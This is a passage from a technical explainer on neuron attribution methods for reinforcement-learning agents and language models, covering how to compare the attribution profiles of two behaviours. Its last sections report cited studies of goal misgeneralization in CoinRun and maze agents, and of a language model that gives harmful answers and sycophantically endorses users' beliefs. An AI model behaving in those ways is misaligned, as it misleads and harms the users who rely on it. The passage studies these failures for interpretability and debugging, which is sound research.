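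The policy gradient at the actual activation also gives 0.21, without integrating along a path. Integration therefore adds nothing in this example when the sampled answers are kept fixed, though it can still help if the log-odds don't change linearly. Sampling new answers at every point would take more compute, and few answers near the zero baseline would probably be right, so their rewards might not be very informative.

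### Whether the reward scores find useful neurons

Li and colleagues first tested the scores by ablating the highest-scoring features, which a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the activations. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, while ablating random features lowered it only to 59.8%. On a test without reasoning problems, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a slightly smaller drop than with random features.

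They also multiplied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to test whether accuracy improved. These "neurons" are the coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer block adds its output, so the axes may be less meaningful than those of a ReLU layer. The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

| How the neurons were chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
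|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 82.41 | 63.00 | 10.00 | 24.75 |
| At random | 82.86 | 63.20 | 16.67 | 26.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.94 | 64.40 | 13.33 | 29.29 |
| Integrated Policy Gradient | 84.61 | 65.80 | 20.00 | 33.33 |

The plain version of integrated gradients explained the log probability of the answer's tokens, with the text held fixed, so the comparison mostly concerns the choice of output. It suggests that expected reward is the better target for raising accuracy. The path seems to have a smaller effect. The policy gradient without integration reached 64.60% on MATH-500 and 16.67% on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so integrating along the path added only one solved problem there.

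Results were also weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA-Diamond, amplifying random neurons gave 27.78% and amplifying the chosen ones gave 27.27%.

Li and colleagues also compared the scores with direct ablation. They ablated random groups of neurons, kept the groups whose removal lowered accuracy most, and measured how many of those neurons each method had also ranked in about the top 5%. On the Qwen model, the overlap was 31% for Integrated Policy Gradient, 9% for integrated gradients and 6% for random neurons. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours Integrated Policy Gradient because both it and the ablation test concern whether the answer is correct.

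They also varied the baseline. On GSM8K, amplifying the top neurons gave 84.60% with a baseline of zero, 84.45% with the mean activation and 84.00% with random noise, compared with 82.41% for the unaltered model. These numbers hardly separate the three. Weakening the neurons separated them clearly. Accuracy fell to about 11% with one of the first two baselines and 21% with the other, but only to 78% with noise. (The text reverses the zero and mean figures for amplification, so it isn't certain which of them gave 11%.)

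Li and colleagues conclude that the method is highly robust to any reasonable baseline. The weakening test supports the narrower claim that the method finds some important neurons with any reasonable baseline. But neither test compares the lists of neurons that different baselines produce, and two quite different lists could have similar effects on accuracy.

### Other recent work on agents

Most recent studies of what drives an agent's actions use simpler scores than integrated gradients or units larger than single neurons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied attribution patching, which approximates patching with a single gradient, to two models that control robots. The approximation matched actual patching closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in the early layers. An analyst should therefore check gradient scores against interventions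 for each new agent.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) uses integrated gradients to explain action sequences, with a corrupted observation as the baseline, but it assigns scores to input tokens rather than hidden neurons. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied language models that operate websites. It amplified each layer's MLP output tenfold, added noise to each attention head, and measured the change in the probability of a valid token.

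Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, argue that explanations in terms of single neurons scale poorly and that individual neurons seldom have a clear meaning. They trained small policy networks with a penalty on long connections, which encouraged separate modules to form for movement along different axes. They confirmed what the modules did by editing weights.

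The most detailed recent account of hidden units in a game-playing agent doesn't use gradient attribution either. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already used probes and interventions to show that this kind of agent forms plans. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel of the hidden state and found that many store future moves. A high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in the direction that channel represents.

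They labelled 59 channels as holding the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous time step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. A separate set of four channels holds the next action and feeds the policy head. Changing these made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 99.7% of cases.

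Integrated gradients from an action logit to the final hidden state would probably give most of the credit to those four channels. That would be correct for the policy head but would miss the plan behind the move. To find the plan, an analyst could start the path at the hidden state from an earlier time step, run the network forward with the recorded observations, and attribute the logit difference at the later step. The scores would then show which stored moves led to the later action, but computing them would require a forward and backward pass through every time step in between.

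## Comparing the attribution profiles of two behaviours

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an agent relies on the same neurons when it jumps at enemies as when it jumps over gaps. The analyst can average each neuron's score separately over many enemy jumps and many gap jumps, then compare the two sets of averages, called attribution profiles. Comparing scores from one frame of each behaviour isn't enough, because any two frames differ in many ways.

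No published study appears to have compared the attribution profiles of two behaviours in an agent using integrated gradients from a logit difference to hidden neurons. The closest work compares tasks in language models or uses other scores. The procedure below therefore combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

### Choosing the frames

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, advises against defining a behaviour by one action in one state. An explanation based on such a definition can overfit to that state, and the definition can't cover behaviours that take several steps, such as overtaking. If the analyst controls the simulator, a rule such as "the agent prefers jumping, an enemy is within two squares and there is no gap" is enough to define a behaviour. If nobody knows what the agent's behaviours are, clustering can suggest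 some. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clusters segments of recorded play, and in one cluster the agent is moving downwards.

The rule should use the agent's most probable action, not the one it sampled. If the policy gives jumping a probability of 60%, the same frame sometimes leads to a jump and sometimes to a wait, but the attributions stay the same because they depend only on the activations.

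Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 500 frames from five levels provide much less information than 500 frames from 500 levels. It is better to take a few frames from each of many levels, and to keep all frames from a level in the same subset when splitting the data.

The analyst then uses the same layer, logit difference and rule for choosing baselines for both behaviours, even when the behaviours are opposites. For instance, the neuron g from an earlier example is 1 over solid ground and 0 over a gap, and the jump-minus-wait logit difference is 1 − 2g. From a baseline of 0.5, the neuron's attribution is 1 over a gap and −1 on solid ground. The opposite signs show that one neuron drives both choices. If the analyst switched to wait minus jump for the solid-ground frames, both attributions would be 1 and would no longer show this.

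In a convolutional layer, an enemy on the left and an enemy on the right activate different neurons of the same channel. Comparing neuron by neuron would make the two cases look unrelated, so it usually makes sense to add up each channel's scores over all positions first. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* did this with integrated gradients for 50,000 pictures and the image classifier ResNet-50, adding up positive and negative scores separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals too, so a net score there hides large contributions that cancel out. The two totals became less correlated in later layers.

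### Averages and similarity measures

The comparison requires two averages for each neuron. The average signed score shows which action the neuron contributed to overall, and the average absolute score shows how large its contributions were, regardless of direction.

The usual measure for two signed profiles p and q is cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the profiles are proportional, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are exact opposites. A few neurons with large scores can determine it almost entirely. Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because the many neurons with scores near zero count as much as the few with large scores.

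The third measure is the overlap between the k neurons with the highest average absolute scores in each profile. It ignores signs, so the analyst should also count how many of the shared neurons have the same sign in both. Papers report overlap either as a share of each list or as the Jaccard index, and the two are easy to mix up. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. If two lists of ten share five neurons, the overlap is 50% of each list, but the Jaccard index is 5/15, or 33%.

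### When is a similarity high?

A cosine of 0.7 between the profiles for enemy jumps and gap jumps is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the shortfall from 1 is noise. To estimate this, the analyst can split the enemy levels into two random halves, compute a profile from each and take the cosine between them, then do the same for the gap levels. If two profiles of the same behaviour have a cosine of only 0.72, then 0.7 between behaviours is little evidence of a difference. The comparison between behaviours should also use profiles computed from half the levels, since smaller samples give noisier profiles.

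For signed profiles, dividing the cosine between the two behaviours by the geometric mean of their split-half cosines roughly corrects for noise. If the split-half cosines are 0.8 for enemy jumps and 0.7 for gap jumps, and the cosine between the behaviours is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.6/√(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.8.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the two profiles differ at all. The analyst pools the levels, reassigns them at random to "enemy" and "gap", recomputes the similarity, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real similarity is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the profiles differ. With enough data, almost any two behaviours will pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that the difference is large.

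To test whether two behaviours share more neurons than expected, many papers compare the overlap with that between random sets of neurons. This test is very easy to pass. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used probes (small classifiers) to select neurons in two related language models, each tested on its own set of questions. Of the 13 neurons on either list, only three were on both, yet the probability of an overlap that large by chance was about 4 in 10 trillion.

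Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make a more useful comparison in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They scored neurons on 46 tasks in six language models by applying attribution patching to logit differences. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if both tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 3.0% if they didn't. Random sets of that size would overlap by 0.1% at most. So even tasks from different domains share at least 30 times as many neurons as chance predicts, presumably because some neurons are useful for nearly everything. An analyst studying the agent should therefore include a third behaviour that has no obvious connection to jumping, and check whether enemy jumps and gap jumps share more neurons with each other than with that behaviour.

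An average profile can also misrepresent the individual frames. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used a form of IG-inputs to select the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The neurons selected in at least half the examples typically made up only 3.9% of those selected for any one example. It therefore helps to report, for each neuron near the top of the average profile, the share of frames in which it ranks near the top.

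### Subtracting profiles

We can find where two behaviours differ by subtracting one attribution profile from the other or by integrating along a path between the two states, but these methods give different answers. In the jump and wait example, the logit difference is h₁h₂ − h₂, where h₁ is speed and h₂ shows whether an enemy is in view. At (h₁, h₂) = (2, 1) the agent prefers jumping at the enemy, and at (0, 1) it stands still and prefers waiting.

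| Calculation | Neuron 1 (speed) | Neuron 2 (enemy) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping state (2, 1), from zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Waiting state (0, 1), from zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Jumping minus waiting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct path from (0, 1) to (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under both methods, the attributions sum to 2, because the logit difference rises from −1 to 1. But subtracting the profiles is equivalent to integrating along a path through the baseline, from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (2, 1). On the first leg, the enemy disappears while the agent is standing still. This removes the agent's reason to wait and gives neuron 2 a score of 1. On the direct path, neuron 2 never changes, so its score is 0.

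The difference between the two profiles depends on the baseline value of neuron 2, d, but not on that of neuron 1. It is 1 + d for neuron 1 and 1 − d for neuron 2. If the baseline is the mean over play in which an enemy is in view half the time, d is 0.5 and the differences are 1.5 and 0.5.

This doesn't make subtraction wrong. Each score is the neuron's change from the baseline, Δ, times its average gradient along the path, G. For a jumping state J and a waiting state W, the difference between a neuron's two scores splits exactly into two parts:

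Δ_J G_J − Δ_W G_W = (Δ_J − Δ_W) × (G_J + G_W)/2 + (G_J − G_W) × (Δ_J + Δ_W)/2

The first part comes from a difference in how active the neuron is, and the second from a difference in how the policy head responds to it. For neuron 1, G is 1/2 in both states, while Δ is 2 in one and 0 in the other, so its whole difference comes from activity. For neuron 2, Δ is 1 in both states, while G is 0 in one and −1 in the other, so its whole difference comes from the response. Subtraction shows that the policy head responds differently to the enemy neuron in the two states, which the direct path can't show because the neuron's activation doesn't change. The direct path is better for finding which neurons' changes turned a preference for waiting into one for jumping.

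In many agents, the policy head that follows the last hidden layer is linear. G is then the same in every frame, so the baseline cancels and the two methods agree. Any difference between the two behaviours' profiles for that layer comes from the activations.

Comparing two behaviours by direct paths requires pairs of frames, one from each behaviour. If there are no natural pairs, the analyst can draw random pairs and average the attributions. This is expected gradients with one behaviour's frames as the baselines for the other's.

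### Three confounds

The frames for the two behaviours may differ in ways unrelated to how the policy treats enemies and gaps. If the agent usually runs faster when it meets enemies than when it meets gaps, neurons that respond to speed will have different scores in the two profiles, even if the policy head treats enemies and gaps alike. Matching the frames on speed, position in the level and anything else that varies, or creating them in the simulator, fixes this. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by feeding the same observations to a robot's policy network after it has learned each of several behaviours, which works only because the network itself changes. It compares the activations of hidden units rather than their attributions.

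Differences in logit size are easier to handle. If the average logit difference is 6 for enemy jumps and 1 for gap jumps, nearly every neuron may have a larger score for enemy jumps, and subtracting one profile from the other will mostly reflect this difference in scale. Cosine similarity ignores each profile's overall size, but frames with large logits still dominate the profile. Dividing each frame's scores by the sum of their absolute values fixes this. Dividing by their net sum is a mistake because it inflates scores that nearly cancel, turning 3 and −2.9 into 30 and −29.

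The baseline can change the similarity completely. For example, a linear policy head might have a logit difference of 5c + e + g, where c is always 1, e is 1 if there is an enemy and g is 1 if there is a gap. The table compares enemy jumps, with activations (c, e, g) = (1, 1, 0), and gap jumps, with activations (1, 0, 1).

| Baseline | Profile for enemies | Profile for gaps | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
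| Zero | (5, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 0.96 |
| Same frame without the enemy or gap | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Mean of all these frames | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

With zero as the baseline, the behaviours look almost identical because the constant neuron dominates both profiles. The −1 in the last row is an artefact of taking the mean over only these two behaviours. With a linear policy head, scores relative to the mean of a set of frames average to zero over that set, so if the set contains only two behaviours, their profiles have to be opposites. The mean should therefore come from a broad sample of play. Subtracting the profiles gives (0, 1, −1) in all three rows, so in the last hidden layer the difference between two profiles is much more reliable than their similarity.

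The attribution method has to stay the same too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that IG-inputs and RelP selected for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the sets that IG-inputs selected for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

### Do shared neurons mean a shared mechanism?

Suppose the agent's memory makes the policy head compute a₁a₂ in underground levels and min(a₁ + a₂, 1) above ground. As in the earlier intervention examples, each neuron scores 1/2 when both activations are 1, so the two profiles are identical. But in underground levels the agent needs both neurons to be active to prefer jumping, while above ground it needs only one.

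Trained language models show something similar on a larger scale. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of subnetworks that perform the same task. Each pair overlapped by 49% to 67% in their components, but by only 4% to 6% in the connections between them. Some of the component overlap is expected by chance, because each subnetwork contains more than half of all the components. In the task of identifying which of two people received something, the observed overlap was 64%, while two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that different tasks use the same components through partly different connections.

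A stricter test is whether the units found for one task can perform the other. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes tasks whose circuits share many components but mostly fail at each other's task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a sequence overlapped more than most pairs did (0.36 to 0.42, against 0.20 to 0.30) but did worse than other circuits when tested across tasks.

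Any measure of overlap gives one number for both directions, so it also cannot show when this kind of transfer works in only one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared two phrasings of a task about matching entities with their attributes. The circuit for the first phrasing recovered only 39% of the model's behaviour on the second, compared with 93% for the second phrasing's own circuit. The circuit for the second phrasing recovered 96% of the behaviour on the first, compared with 108% for the first phrasing's own circuit. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.46.

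A high transfer score can be misleading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit can score well on another task simply because it leaves out units that work against the right answer, a problem that also affects faithfulness on a single task.

### Do different neurons mean different mechanisms?

A difference between two attribution profiles is even weaker evidence that the policy head computes the two behaviours differently. For the AND gate min(a₁, a₂), for instance, integrated gradients credits only the neuron with the slightly smaller activation. If one neuron's activation is usually slightly smaller near enemies and the other's near gaps, the average profiles will differ even though the policy head computes the same function in both cases.

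*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* gives an example from a trained language model. Its probes predict from a few neurons whether the model is making up an answer. The neurons selected on different sets of questions overlapped only partly, and some selections shared no neurons, but a probe trained on one set still worked on the others. This is probably because many neurons carry the same information and the selection method picks a few of them more or less arbitrarily. These results are evidence about what the neurons encode, but they don't show whether the model uses them.

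Han and colleagues intervened on the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. Tasks in the same domain thus depended heavily on one another's top neurons, although their lists of top neurons overlapped by only about 13%.

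Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the overlap between their attribution profiles might only reflect similar inputs. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows how much the apparent sharing between tasks depends on the size of the units. Removing individual neurons hurt each task most when the neurons came from its own set. Removing attention heads and whole MLP blocks chosen with IG-inputs made much less distinction between tasks: a task lost only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from losing its own set than from losing another task's. Grouping an agent's neurons into channels or larger blocks is therefore likely to increase the apparent sharing.

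The same kind of test would work for the agent. The analyst divides the top neurons into those on both lists, those only on the enemy list and those only on the gap list, then silences each group and measures the logit difference in both kinds of frame. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) divides neurons this way for four tasks in models that process images and text, with random groups of the same size as a control. Separating the shared neurons can change the result. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), suppressing a task's top neurons affected only that task in three of seven models. In the other four, the effect was limited to that task only after the neurons shared by all the tasks were removed from the lists.

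How much two profiles overlap can also depend on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) compared the sets of neurons that carry information to the same target from two different sources, such as two ways of producing speech. In a convolutional layer, the two sets overlapped no more than in shuffled data, but in a recurrent layer they overlapped far more than in shuffled data.

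### Positive and negative filters in a sentiment network

Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance to make an early comparison of this kind. They computed whether each of the 256 filters in their sentiment network had positive or negative conductance on about 4,000 sentences. Apart from scores close to zero, nearly every filter was either always positive or always negative, which they describe as a division of labour.

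Some of this pattern may come from the method. If the layers after the filters were linear and no filter's activation ever fell below its baseline value, each filter's attribution would keep the same sign on every sentence, whatever the network had learned. The real network has another layer of ten neurons before its output, so signs could flip, but they rarely do. This shows that the filters have consistent effects, but not that positive and negative verdicts come from separate mechanisms, because both kinds of filter feed the same ten neurons and can influence the same verdict.

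The filters in their image classifier seemed less divided by label. Some had high conductance for pictures with different labels, including one that responded to glare and one that responded to red areas. A profile comparison would count these as shared neurons, even though the pictures share only a colour or a texture.

### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This raises the question of whether attribution can distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the end of the level.

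An early version of the analysis used the hidden-layer tool from *Understanding RL Vision*, which computes attributions for the value function. The coin received positive attribution in ordinary levels, but generally not in levels where it was displaced. In those levels, the factorised groups of channels also no longer included one that clearly detected coins.

Hilton criticised the design of this comparison. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version without the squares that show velocity, so more had changed than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the altered levels both to choose the groups of channels and to compute the scores, so a coin group could have disappeared just because other groups scored higher. Choosing the groups on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed would rule this out. Even then, a lower score for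 the coin could mean that the coin neurons were less active or that the value function responded to them less. The formula for subtraction separates these two effects.

The published paper uses simpler tests. Plain gradients of the value with respect to pixels highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin. The average value over 950 images was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no discernible difference.

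The most important result is that even a perfect attribution of the value can give the wrong explanation of an agent's actions. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stayed there. The value function had learned to favour the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. None of these tests attributed the action logits.

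### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. The same network produces both behaviours using the same actions, so the agent is well suited to comparing attribution profiles, but the researchers who studied it used other methods.

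In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze, at a square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent's preferred action changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than editing the 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track it too, and a profile that put these channels at the top would still be incomplete.

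A later analysis of the same agent found a channel in the last convolutional layer that is highly active when the route to the cheese leads up. In mazes unlike those in training, the agent went up in 95% of the examined cases where the channel was highly active, although the cheese usually lay in another direction. The channel seemed to respond sometimes to the route to the cheese and sometimes to the route to the corner.

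Integrated gradients from the logit for moving up would probably rank this channel highly for both behaviours. This ranking would be correct for the policy head, since the channel means "go up" in both cases. The behaviours differ in what activates the channel, so the difference would show only in the profile of an earlier layer, such as the one with the 11 cheese channels.

### Two unwanted behaviours in a language model

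OpenAI researchers have compared two behaviours of language models by attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that gave broadly harmful answers after training on inaccurate health information, and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The units are latents, directions in activation space that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Each latent's score for a completion is

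δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here, a is the activation vector at a prompt token, ā is its average over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the completion's log-loss. This approximation uses one gradient and a mean baseline, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that integrated gradients could refine it. The scores don't add up to the change in the output, because the autoencoder has about two million overlapping directions.

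They computed each score for an unwanted and an acceptable completion of the same prompt and subtracted one from the other. The problem with subtraction in the jump and wait example doesn't arise here, because the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions. The difference between the scores is therefore the score for a single output, the log probability of the unwanted completion minus that of the acceptable one. This is equivalent to attributing a logit difference in a single state.

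They averaged these differences over 35 pairs of completions for the harmful answers and 148 pairs for the endorsements. For each behaviour, they took the 100 latents with the largest average differences and tested them by steering. More of these latents changed the behaviour than did the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the problem model and a well-behaved one.

The same latent ranked first for both behaviours. It seems to represent provocative or extreme language, and amplifying it in a well-behaved model increased harmful answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. This is better evidence of a shared cause than overlap alone, because the intervention affected both behaviours. But it doesn't show how much the latent contributed when the models misbehaved without steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also don't report how many of the other 99 latents appear on both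 lists, so the two mechanisms could otherwise be quite different.
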